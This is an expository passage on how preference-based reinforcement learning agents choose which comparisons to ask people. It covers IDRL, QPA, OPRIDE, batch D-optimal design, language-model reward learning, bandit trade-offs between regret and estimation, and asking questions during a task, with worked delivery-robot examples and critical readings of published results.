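Step 3 uses the Bradley-Terry model, where a segment's utility is the sum of the predicted rewards over its steps. The program adjusts the network to make the person's answers as probable as possible.

A linear utility for the delivery robot has one unknown weight, but a reward model must assign rewards in every situation the agent could encounter. The comparisons that would improve the model most may be about situations that no good policy reaches.

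### Questions that cannot change the policy

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a robot that collects food in a small grid. It can ask its owner to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Walls and a limit of four moves leave only two routes that could be best. Both routes include the cherry and neither includes the pear, so only the ratings of the apple and the corn matter. A program that tries to learn every reward equally well asks four questions when two would be enough.

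The expected total reward of a policy π, called its return, is

G(π) = Σ_s f^π(s) r(s)

where r(s) is the reward in state s and f^π(s) is the expected number of visits to it, with later visits discounted. This is a linear utility in which the visit counts form the outcome vector and the rewards are the weights. If two policies visit a state equally often, its reward cancels out of the difference between their returns.

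Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) named the problem in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where they sought to explain why elaborate rules for choosing pairs often do little better than random choice. In their demonstration, an agent had to cross a plane from (1, 1) to (10, 10) using only eight comparisons. One version chose pairs at random, and another chose the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most. In both versions, most comparisons were about places outside the area that the current policy visited, so the answers did little to improve that policy.

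Their remedy, QPA, chooses random pairs from only the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. It also draws half of the policy's training data from these trajectories, so the agent learns most about the situations the answers cover. Finally, it cuts each pair of 50-step segments into 20 shorter pairs and gives each one the original pair's answer.

Hu and colleagues justify the focus on recent behaviour with a bound:

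average error in the estimated value of the current policy ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

where ε is the average error of the reward model on the states and actions that the policy visits, and α is the error from estimating long-run values. With γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.01 can add 1 to the error. Mistakes about unvisited states add nothing. However, the bound covers only the current policy. To find out whether a very different policy would be better, the designer also needs accurate rewards for the states that policy would visit.

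The table gives average returns on simulated movement tasks. PEBBLE and SURF are earlier methods that choose pairs by disagreement, and SURF also generates its own answers for pairs on which its reward model is confident. The "true reward" column gives the returns of an agent trained on the real reward function. A program used that function to answer every question without mistakes.

| Task | Comparisons | True reward | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
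|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 949 | 389 | 611 | 803 |
| Cheetah running | 100 | 812 | 521 | 462 | 653 |
| Four-legged running | 1,000 | 660 | 410 | 431 | 496 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 503 | 385 | 333 | 467 |
| Humanoid standing | 5,000 | 503 | 28 | 45 | 79 |

QPA had the highest average in all 15 combinations of task and number of comparisons that Hu and colleagues tested. Each average came from five runs, so some of these leads could be due to chance. On four-legged walking, for example, QPA averaged 670 and PEBBLE 491, but both had standard deviations of about 300. Results on three tasks support the diagnosis better, because changing only PEBBLE's choice of pairs improved its performance considerably.

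An independent test was less favourable. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran both methods on six tasks from Meta-World, a standard collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. QPA and PEBBLE both averaged a 53% success rate. QPA was much better at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) but much worse at closing a window (26% against 60%). Recent behaviour may be a poor source of questions when the arm has not yet come near the window, because all the recent segments are then about equally bad.

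### Asking about the difference between good policies

Lindner and colleagues choose questions by their relevance to the final choice instead of by their age. Their method, information directed reward learning (IDRL), first makes a short list of policies that might be best. It does this by Thompson sampling, drawing plausible reward functions from the belief and training a policy for each. It then chooses a question in two steps:

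1. Find the two policies π₁ and π₂ on the list for which the difference in return, G(π₁) − G(π₂), is most uncertain.
2. Ask the question whose answer gives the most information about that difference.

In the food example, suppose one route adds the apple and the other adds the corn. The robot's beliefs about the rewards are independent, with a variance of 9 for the cherry and 1 each for the apple and the corn. A rule that targets the reward model selects the cherry for the first question because its reward is the most uncertain. But the difference in reward between the routes has a variance of 2, which an exact rating of the cherry doesn't reduce. An exact rating of the apple reduces it to 1, and one of the corn then reduces it to 0. If the owner never makes mistakes, a single comparison of the apple with the corn also settles which route is better.

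Lindner and colleagues considered choosing questions to identify the best policy directly. They rejected this because a program cannot track a probability for every possible policy, and because this approach would use questions to distinguish between policies with nearly equal returns.

IDRL still doesn't calculate the expected value of information. Its first step selects the pair of policies whose difference is most uncertain, regardless of how large that difference is. Suppose one policy leads another by 10 points with a standard deviation of 3, while two other policies are tied with a standard deviation of 2. IDRL selects the first pair, although it is already almost certain which of those two policies is better. The short list limits this problem, since Thompson sampling rarely produces a policy that is almost certainly worse.

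In one experiment, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 ratings of short clips, the average regret was as follows.

| Rule | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, short list updated only once | 7.6 | 12 |

IDRL's gain came from learning the relevant parts of the reward, since its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall. The full version took about 40 hours of computing, compared with two or three for the simpler rules, because it kept training new candidate policies.

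The advantage was less consistent in a larger test with neural networks and 1,400 comparisons on each of eight movement tasks. IDRL learned faster on average, but it did worse than asking random questions on a few tasks, including one with a running cheetah. It also took about 80 hours on a graphics processor instead of 20. Programs supplied all the answers in these experiments.

The savings depend on the environment staying the same. If someone removes a wall and the pear comes within reach, the robot has no rating for it.

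### Ten questions about recorded behaviour

Sometimes the agent cannot collect new behaviour at all and has to learn from a fixed set of recordings, an arrangement known as offline reinforcement learning. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, apply a similar idea to this case. Their program fits several reward models to resampled versions of the answers and trains a value function for each one. A value function predicts the total future reward from a given point. The program then searches for two value functions, V_i and V_j, and two recorded trajectories, τ₁ and τ₂, that maximise

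| [V_i(τ₁) − V_j(τ₁)] − [V_i(τ₂) − V_j(τ₂)] |

The subtraction removes differences between value functions that don't affect the choice. Suppose one value function gives two trajectories 10 and 4, and another gives them 6 and 0. The functions differ by 4 points on each trajectory, but both rate the first trajectory 6 points higher than the second, so the score is zero. If the first function instead gives 7 and 5 and the second gives 5 and 7, they rank the trajectories in opposite orders, and the score is 4. Defresne and colleagues' rule scores solutions one at a time, so it could not distinguish these cases.

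OPRIDE also guards against over-optimisation, in which training favours behaviour that the reward model scores too highly. Where the value functions disagree most, it lowers the discount factor so that uncertain future rewards count for less. Discount factors of about 0.7 to 0.8 worked well.

The theoretical analysis splits the regret of the final policy into two parts. If we leave out logarithms, the bound has the form

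√( C / [N(1 − γ)²] ) + √( κd / [K(1 − γ)] )

where N is the number of recordings and K is the number of comparisons. C is larger when the recordings cover good behaviour poorly, d measures how complex the possible reward functions are, and κ reflects the curvature of the answer model. Four times as many comparisons halve the second part but do not reduce the first. More questions therefore cannot make up for recordings that lack good behaviour. The proof concerns a procedure that compares whole policies over a set of plausible rewards, so it does not strictly cover the program in the experiments.

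With ten comparisons per task, OPRIDE's individual scores on ten Meta-World tasks average 67.3, although the paper prints 65.3. IDRL averaged 57.0, and the methods that chose pairs by disagreement or used a transformer as the reward model averaged about 30. OPRIDE's lead over IDRL was smaller on six maze tasks, 56.8 against 52.8. Yang and colleagues mention no human participants in these experiments, and researchers normally generate the answers on such tasks from the known reward.

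A separate comparison kept the lower discount factors and changed only the rule for choosing pairs. These are three of its seven tasks.

| Task | Random pairs | Disagreement | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping an object | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |
| Inserting a peg | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| Reaching a point | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |

Choosing comparisons by disagreement beat choosing them at random on only three of the seven tasks, which is consistent with Hu and colleagues' diagnosis. OPRIDE had the highest average on all seven.

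But a high score doesn't always show that the questions were useful. Yang and colleagues also trained an agent on a reward of zero everywhere, which requires no comparisons. Offline methods keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, so the agent can still learn something. This agent scored 57.5 on a pushing task, close to OPRIDE's 59.1 and far above IDRL's 30.7, but only 29.0 on a sweeping task. Results on the sweeping task are therefore much better evidence of how well a method chooses its questions.

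### Collecting first and asking in batches

All these methods need a person to be available repeatedly while the agent trains. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the questioning from the training. The agent first collects many pairs of trajectories without asking questions, and the program then sends a selection of them to the decision maker in one batch.

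They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Each trajectory has a vector of feature totals, φ(τ), and each pair has a difference x = φ(τ) − φ(τ′). The program summarises past questions in a matrix:

V = λI + Σ x xᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant above 1. A larger determinant of V means a smaller region of plausible weights.

To collect behaviour, the program draws random weights from its belief, trains a policy for them, and pairs one of its trajectories with one from a reference policy. Collection continues until asking about every new pair would multiply the determinant by more than 1 + C, where C is a constant set by the designer. The program then chooses how many times, n_x, to ask about each pair so as to maximise

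log det( V + Σ n_x x xᵀ )

with no more questions in total than there are pairs. Statisticians call this D-optimal design. A greedy search adds one question at a time and gains at least 63% of the largest possible increase, by the same theorem on submodular functions that applies to sets of options. It stops early if the determinant reaches the value that asking about every pair once would have given.

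For the delivery robot, let the features be speed and care, each divided by 10, and let λ = 2. The feature differences are (0.8, −0.8) for A and C, (0.3, −0.5) for A and B, and (0.5, −0.3) for B and C. The determinant starts at 4, and asking about each pair once would raise it to 8.00. Asking "A or C?" raises it to 6.56, and asking it again raises it to 9.12. This exceeds 8.00, so the program stops after two questions instead of three.

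The example also shows weaknesses in this method. Asking "A or C?" a second time is useless if the person just repeats their first answer. The determinant doesn't account for how predictable an answer is, although a reply that is already 98% certain carries less than a tenth as much information as one that is equally likely to go either way. It also gives equal weight to uncertainty about every combination of features, so the questions stay relevant to good policies only because of how the program collects trajectories.

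The guarantee concerns cumulative regret over T rounds, in each of which the agent produces one pair of trajectories. With probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ O( √( (1 + C) κ d³ T log³(dT/δ) ) )

If we ignore the logarithm, the average regret per round falls in proportion to 1/√T, so running a hundred times as many rounds cuts it to a tenth. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of T. With the robot's two features and C = 1, the formula allows about 18 batches in 1,000 rounds. Several people can answer a batch at the same time, or one person can answer it when convenient.

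The result does not guarantee fewer questions in total. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, any method needs a number of comparisons proportional to T to keep regret of order √T. Their experiment suggests that an easier problem may need far fewer. On one task, balancing a pole on a moving cart with a program supplying the answers, all versions of their method did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, and the version with D-optimal design needed far fewer comparisons. The experiment compared this way of choosing pairs only with simpler versions of the same method, so it does not show whether D-optimal design is better than IDRL or QPA.

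### Better behaviour and easier questions

Even a good rule can only choose from the behaviour that the agent has produced. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore direct the agent towards behaviour that could be both good and informative. Their program learns a model of the environment and uses it to imagine several steps ahead. It plans the actions that maximise

predicted reward + λ_r × reward uncertainty + λ_d × uncertainty about the environment

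summed over those steps, plus a similar term for everything that comes later. The agent takes the first action and plans again. When it is time to ask, the program ranks pairs from the agent's entire history and prefers those with high predicted rewards and high uncertainty. This differs from QPA's use of recent behaviour only, because an old segment remains eligible if it looks promising.

On ten Meta-World tasks with simulated answers, UBP2's success rate averaged 76.1% over the whole of training. A version without the uncertainty terms and the special choice of pairs averaged 62.6%, and two earlier methods averaged about 61%. All used numbers of comparisons typical of earlier work. When Nabail and colleagues removed only the special choice of pairs, the average fell to 69.3%. When they removed only the reward uncertainty from the planning formula, it fell less, to 75.5%, so choosing good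 questions mattered more than exploring where the reward was uncertain.

SENIOR addresses a different problem, that people may struggle to compare the segments a program selects as informative. If the robot arm barely moves in either segment, the answer is close to a guess. Ni and colleagues first keep the pairs in which the arm moves farthest, then select from these the pairs in which its direction differs most between the two segments. The agent also gets a bonus for visiting states that are common in the compared segments but rare in its own experience.

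The measure of direction may be flawed. The program finds the main axis of each movement and multiplies the two axis vectors, but an axis can point either way. Unless the software fixes the sign, two identical movements could look like opposites.

On the six Meta-World tasks, SENIOR raised the average success rate of PEBBLE from 53% to 86%, and that of MRN, another earlier method, from 54% to 97%. The answers came from a program that never makes mistakes and could judge two nearly motionless segments as easily as any others, so the results cannot show that easier questions lead to more accurate answers. The improvement must come from more relevant segments or from the exploration bonus.

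### Comparing answers from a language model

For a language model, the behaviour is a written answer to a prompt, which the reward model scores as a whole. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) add a measure of uncertainty to the usual training loop. A belief over every parameter of a large network would take too much memory, so they apply the Laplace approximation to the final layer only, which has about 512 parameters.

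The language model writes several answers to a prompt. The program draws one plausible reward model from the belief and takes the answer that scores highest as the favourite. It then picks a rival, y, by the score

J(y) = α × strength of y + (1 − α) × uncertainty about whether the favourite beats y

The program subtracts each quantity's mean over the candidate answers and divides by its standard deviation before adding the two. At α = 1 it picks a strong answer as the rival, and at α = 0 it picks the answer whose comparison with the favourite is most uncertain.

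This scaling avoids the mixed units in Burnat's QUIVER, but when all the candidates are about equally uncertain, dividing by a small standard deviation turns trivial differences into large ones.

Cercola and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using another reward model, PairRM, in place of human annotators. They measured how often the trained reward model predicted PairRM's choices on new prompts, where random guessing would be right half the time.

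| Comparisons | Random pairs | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (average of three runs) | 56.1% | 59.6% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| 3,500 (one run) | 54.9% | 58.7% | 61.6% | 63.5% |

At 1,400 comparisons, choosing pairs raised the reward model's accuracy by about three or four percentage points, but the value of α made almost no difference. Cercola and colleagues suggest that strong rivals become more useful once the reward model is reasonably accurate, which would explain the second row. However, that row comes from a single run, and random pairs gave a lower accuracy with 3,500 comparisons than with 1,400, so chance may have affected the order. The experiment also measured only the reward model's accuracy, not the quality of the answers that the language model learned to write. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy can improve without the answers getting better.

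The prompts came from a collection of conversations in which people preferred helpful and harmless answers. A single reward score merges these two aims, so a company that later wants a more cautious assistant has no weight to adjust. With a separate reward model for each aim, the two scores would form an outcome vector, and a program could ask about the weights directly. Suppose one answer scores 8 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, and another scores 5 and 9. Someone with a linear utility who prefers the first must put a weight of more than 5/8 on helpfulness. Peschl and colleagues' MORAL learns weights over several rewards in this way, though for agents in small grid worlds. An answer's scores are predictions, so an unexpected choice could result from either an unusual weight or an error in one of the reward models, and asking about the same two answers again would not show which.

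## Asking while the policy is already in use

A robot already delivering parcels loses utility on every delivery it makes with the wrong policy. Its designer wants to minimise cumulative regret, the remaining uncertainty about the decision maker's weights, and the number of questions. These objectives conflict, so they have their own Pareto front.

Suppose the decision maker in the delivery robot example never makes a mistake and answers every question before the first of ten deliveries. The weight on speed, w, could be anything from 0 to 1. The table gives the expected regret and the average width of the range in which w could still lie.

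| Questions | Number | Regret over ten deliveries | Remaining range of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.25 | 1.00 |
| "A or C?" | 1 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| "A or C?", then compare the winner with B | 2 | 0 | 0.31 |
| "A or C?", then a question that halves the range | 2 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

None of these plans dominates another. With two questions, the designer can eliminate the regret or get a better estimate of w, but not both.

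### Accuracy against regret

The conflict is sharper when the agent can learn about a policy only by using it. Suppose the average utilities of two policies differ by a gap Δ, and the result of each trial varies around its average with standard deviation σ. The agent mostly uses the better policy, so it already knows that policy's average well. If it tries the worse one n times, then

regret = Δ × n

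error in the estimated gap ≈ σ / √n

error × √regret ≈ σ√Δ

The number of trials cancels out of the last line, so the agent can reduce the error only by accepting more regret. Halving the error quadruples the regret. With a gap of 0.2 and a σ of 1, 100 trials give a regret of 20 and an error of 0.1, while 400 trials give a regret of 80 and an error of 0.05.

*Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design* (Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2023) proves a lower bound on this trade-off. For any way of choosing trials and any way of estimating the gap, there is a problem in which the error times the square root of the regret is at least a fixed constant. The proof, in the *Online Appendix for “Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design”*, compares two problems that differ only in the average of the worse option. Only trials of that option can reveal which problem the agent faces, and each one adds regret. An agent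 with little regret therefore has nearly the same data in both problems, so its estimate must be wrong in at least one of them.

For a gap of 0.2, the constant in the proof is about 0.03, whereas the simple calculation gives 0.45. The theorem therefore shows how error and regret scale, but not how much regret a particular experiment requires. It assumes two options, bounded rewards and a gap that does not shrink as the experiment gets longer. If the two policies were equally good, the agent could try either without regret.

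Simchi-Levi and Wang also give an algorithm that achieves this scaling. It first finds the better option, then keeps trying the worse one with probability 1/(2t^α) at round t, where the designer chooses α between 0 and 1. For α below 1, regret over n rounds grows roughly as n^(1−α), and the error falls as 1/√(n^(1−α)). With α = 0.5, the agent tries the worse policy about 100 times in 10,000 deliveries, which gives a regret of 20 and an error of about 0.1. With α = 0, it uses the worse policy half the time, which gives a regret of 1,000 and an error of 0.02.

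In simulations with a true gap of 1.6, the average estimate over 1,000 runs was within 1% of the truth even at α = 1. But estimates from single runs varied much more as α rose. Simchi-Levi and Wang suggest that their estimator may be responsible. It divides each result by the probability of collecting it, so a result with a 1% chance is multiplied by 100. A designer runs the experiment only once, so this spread matters more than the accuracy of the average.

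A designer who only wants to know which policy is best does not need an accurate estimate of the gap, but finding the best policy still conflicts with avoiding worse ones along the way. Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021), in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, give the example of a company with ten candidate vaccines and 1,000 tests. It wants to find the best vaccine while protecting the people in the tests from the worse ones. They prove that no algorithm is optimal for both goals. An algorithm with the lowest possible long-run regret tries inferior options only about log T times in T rounds, so its chance of picking the wrong option at the end falls no faster than in proportion to 1/T. An algorithm designed to find the best option can make that chance fall exponentially. Their algorithm is a version of UCB with an adjustable bonus, and a larger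 bonus favours finding the best option over keeping regret low.

More detailed feedback improves the trade-off between accurate estimates and low regret. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (Xie, Cao and Xu, 2026) studies choices with several parts, such as a set of advertisements on one page. When the agent sees the result of each part rather than only the total, its estimates become more accurate while its regret stays of the same order. For the robot, this suggests recording separate scores for the route, the driving and the handover.

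### Learning without extra regret

Sometimes the designer can learn what they need by running the best policy. In *The Revenue Cost of Inference in Online Assortment Optimization*, Zuo and Qin (2025) study online shops that want to compare product displays. Zuo and Qin cite an Alibaba test of more than 10 million visits, in which a new way of selecting products earned RMB 5.17 per visit and the old one RMB 4.04, so each visit with the old selection earned RMB 1.13 less on average.

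In Zuo and Qin's model, a comparison requires no loss of revenue exactly when the most profitable displays provide information about everything the comparison depends on. If the best display contains only products 1 and 2, the shop learns nothing from its sales about the appeal of product 3. To evaluate a display that includes product 3, the shop has to show that product to some customers and accept lower revenue from them. When the budget for lost revenue is small, the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to it, so the product of the error and the square root of the regret is again constant.

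The shop should spend this budget on displays that give the most missing information per unit of lost revenue, even if those displays are not part of the comparison. Simulated markets based on Expedia data included cases where learning was free and cases where it was not. These calculations assume that the shop knows the demand for each product. In practice, it must first estimate demand in a pilot, which adds regret.

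Variety in the situations an agent faces may also help. *Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference* (2024) cites Duan and colleagues' argument that regret and estimation error can both be optimal if the people in an experiment differ enough. If A were the best policy on some streets and C on others, a robot that always used the best policy for each street would still gain experience with both.

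Preference questions avoid the trade-off in another way, because the robot can ask about an inferior policy without using it. The decision maker can compare the recorded outcomes of A and C while the robot continues to deliver with B. Asking takes the decision maker's attention but does not itself add regret, although a slow reply does. This works only if the outcomes of A and C are already known.

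### Recommendations that are also questions

A film service has little reason to separate asking from recommending, because users can choose a film from any screen and their choice reveals their tastes. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (Biyik, Yao and colleagues, 2023) examines how much these two aims conflict. Soft attributes are qualities with no agreed definition, such as "funny" or "thought-provoking". The program first learns a numerical description of each film from past ratings. It then uses users' tags for the films to find the direction in which these descriptions change as films get funnier, for example. The program can therefore show five films and ask whether the user wants something funnier.

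The program chooses each screen and question by the score

γ × information gathered + (1 − γ) × quality of the films shown

The program chooses only for information at γ = 1 and only for quality at γ = 0. In a test with ten simulated users and ten questions each, the program generally showed better films during the conversation when γ was lower. Changing γ had only a modest effect on how well it learned the users' tastes. Biyik and colleagues used γ = 0.5 in their other experiments. They found no need to lower it over time, because the information term shrinks as the program learns.

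If the program only asks which film the user prefers, asking may not conflict with recommending, because Viappiani and Boutilier showed that the best set of options to offer is also the best question to ask. Biyik and colleagues note this result, but it doesn't cover their questions about attributes.

Some of the conflict may also come from the quality measure, which sums the expected utilities of all the films shown. In the robot example, this sum is 13 for A and B and 12 for A and C, but A and C have the higher expected utility of the best option (EUBO), 8 against 7.56. Replacing the sum with EUBO would make the two terms of the score agree more closely.

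In a comparison of ways to measure information, expected value of information (EVOI) gave better recommendations than two measures based on entropy. The most effective question asked the user to pick a favourite film and then say whether they wanted more or less of some attribute. On data from the film-rating site MovieLens, this gave rankings 10% to 20% better than asking for a favourite alone, but it counted as one question even though the user had to make two judgements. Allowing for uncertainty about what each attribute means also improved the rankings, by up to 20%. All the users were simulated, including those based on real people's ratings, so the study did not test whether people would find the questions tiresome or could answer them reliably.

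### How long the policy will stay in use

The simple stopping rule compares the EVOI of a question with its cost as if the decision maker will use the policy only once. If N uses remain, the question is worth asking when

N × EVOI per use > cost of the question

After an error-free "A over C", asking "A or B?" is worth 0.125 per use. If 0.3 is deducted for asking, the question isn't worth asking for one or two deliveries, which gain at most 0.25, but it is for three or more, which gain at least 0.375. If the designer doesn't know how many deliveries there will be, they can use the expected number. When every delivery has the same chance of being followed by another, the question is worth asking if that chance is above about 58%.

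The number of uses, N, can also change which question to ask first. Boutilier's formulation ends with a single decision, but a designer can adapt it by multiplying that decision's value by N. The table gives the total expected utility of three plans after subtracting 0.3 for each question.

| Plan | One use | Two uses | Three uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A or C?", then decide | 7.70 | 15.70 | 23.70 |
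| "A or C?", then compare the winner with B | 7.53 | 15.65 | 23.78 |
| "A or B?", then "B or C?" only if the answer is B | 7.64 | 15.76 | 23.89 |

For a single delivery, it is best to ask one question. For two deliveries, the best plan is to ask "A or B?" first and allow for a second question. If the designer asked "A or C?" first, a second question would be worthwhile only with three or more deliveries.

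A longer horizon does not fix every problem with the myopic rule. With the very unreliable decision maker (β = 0.2), each question has an EVOI of zero per delivery, so its total over a thousand deliveries is also zero. The myopic rule would therefore never ask "A or C?", although asking it twice, at a cost of 0.3 each time, would be worthwhile from the second delivery on.

Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, examine a related choice, when to stop experimenting and give everyone the same option. In a simulated population of 100 million with six options, using the option that currently looked best less often made the experiment much shorter and had almost no effect on total regret. Their theory applies when the population is so large that the benefit of finding the best option far outweighs the downsides of experimenting. They warn that when the population is small or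 the options are almost equally good, it may be better to choose quickly and risk a slightly worse option.

### Asking in the middle of a task

A designer can question the decision maker before running the robot, or build one policy that decides at each step whether to act or ask. Assistance games, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, take the second approach. In these games, the person and the robot share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot may ask questions, learn from what the person does, or do work that would be useful whatever the person wants.

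A robot that can ask questions while it acts can avoid those that turn out not to matter. Suppose A scores (10, 10) on an empty street, so it is the best policy there for everyone, and the usual scores apply only in a crowd. If all questions had to come first, the robot would ask "A or C?" before setting out. If it can ask at any time, it can wait until it meets a crowd. If that happens on one day in four, the expected loss from asking on a single day's work falls from 0.3 to 0.075. The saving depends on getting an answer immediately, because the robot loses time while it stands in a crowd waiting for a reply.

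Solving such a game exactly is very difficult, because the robot has to plan for every belief it might hold in every situation. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, use an approximation. Before deployment, their program learns a function Q(s, a; ω) for many possible preferences ω. Q estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and acting in the best way for ω afterwards. During use, the program keeps a belief about ω and repeats these steps:

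1. Consider pairs of actions available in the current situation.
2. For each pair, predict how either answer would change the belief, and calculate the EVOI.
3. If the highest EVOI exceeds a threshold c, ask the person which action is better and update the belief.
4. Take the action with the highest expected Q.

The paper's formula for EVOI appears to contain a mistake. It takes the best action separately for each possible ω and then averages, as if the robot already knew what the person wanted. In the robot example, that average is 8.125 both before and after the question "A or C?", so the formula would give the question no value. The same is true of every question, so the program would have no reason to ask any. The paper correctly describes EVOI in words as the expected improvement in the action the robot actually chooses.

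The approximation makes two errors that Myers and colleagues expect to partly offset each other. It overestimates how well the robot will act later, because Q is calculated as if ω will be known from the next step onwards. It also leaves out the benefit of later questions, because EVOI is calculated as if the current question were the last. Suppose the best turn at a junction further ahead depends on ω. The program calculates the value of driving towards the junction as if the best turn will be known on arrival. This is nearly right if the robot can ask there, but an overestimate if nobody is available to answer.

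Myers and colleagues tested the method on a simulated motorway with 22 people, who each answered questions during five drives per method. They compared it with two alternatives, one that asked at random and one that asked whenever the value of the best action was uncertain. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | EVOI | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
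| Time in preferred lane | 56% | 51% | 47% |
| Number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeated questions | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| "Drove in the way I wanted" (out of 7) | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

The clearest differences are in speed and repeated questions. Most questions from the uncertainty rule were repeats, probably because uncertainty about a value can stay high even when the answer would not change what the car does. The differences in lane-keeping are small compared with their standard errors. People rated the EVOI method significantly higher than random questioning on all five survey items, but significantly higher than the uncertainty rule only on whether the car asked at important moments.

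The method also did better than both alternatives when a simulated robot arm had to push a block to a location that only a simulated expert knew. Myers and colleagues varied the threshold c to trace a front between performance and the number of questions in both the driving and pushing tasks. The threshold therefore has the same effect as a penalty on each question, but they set it by trial and error to get the number of questions they wanted.

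The horizon also affects these calculations. In the driving experiment, the discount factor was 0.8, so a benefit that recurs at every step counts as if it lasted only about five steps. But a preferred speed may apply to the whole journey and to every later one. The program will undervalue questions about lasting preferences like this unless the designer lowers c.

Comparing two actions can also be harder than comparing two outcomes. In the model, people judge an action by all its later effects, but a passenger choosing between "change lane" and "slow down" may think only about the next few seconds. People may be unable to picture the actions of a robot arm with many joints, so Myers and colleagues suggest showing simulations of them. They also acknowledge that city driving may not leave time for an answer, and propose predicting valuable questions several steps ahead.

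A wrong model of the person causes more harm when the robot acts on each answer immediately. Suppose w is 0.7 and the designer wrongly assumes that answers are always correct. The person has a 17% chance of saying "C over A", in which case the robot switches to C and loses 3.2 on every delivery compared with A. A separate questioning phase lets the designer test the learned weights before the robot uses them. A robot that learns while working needs later checks instead, such as an occasional repeat of an old question. Over 100 deliveries, a check with a penalty of 0.3 adds only 0.003 per delivery, but it helps only if the model lets the new answer overturn the old one.
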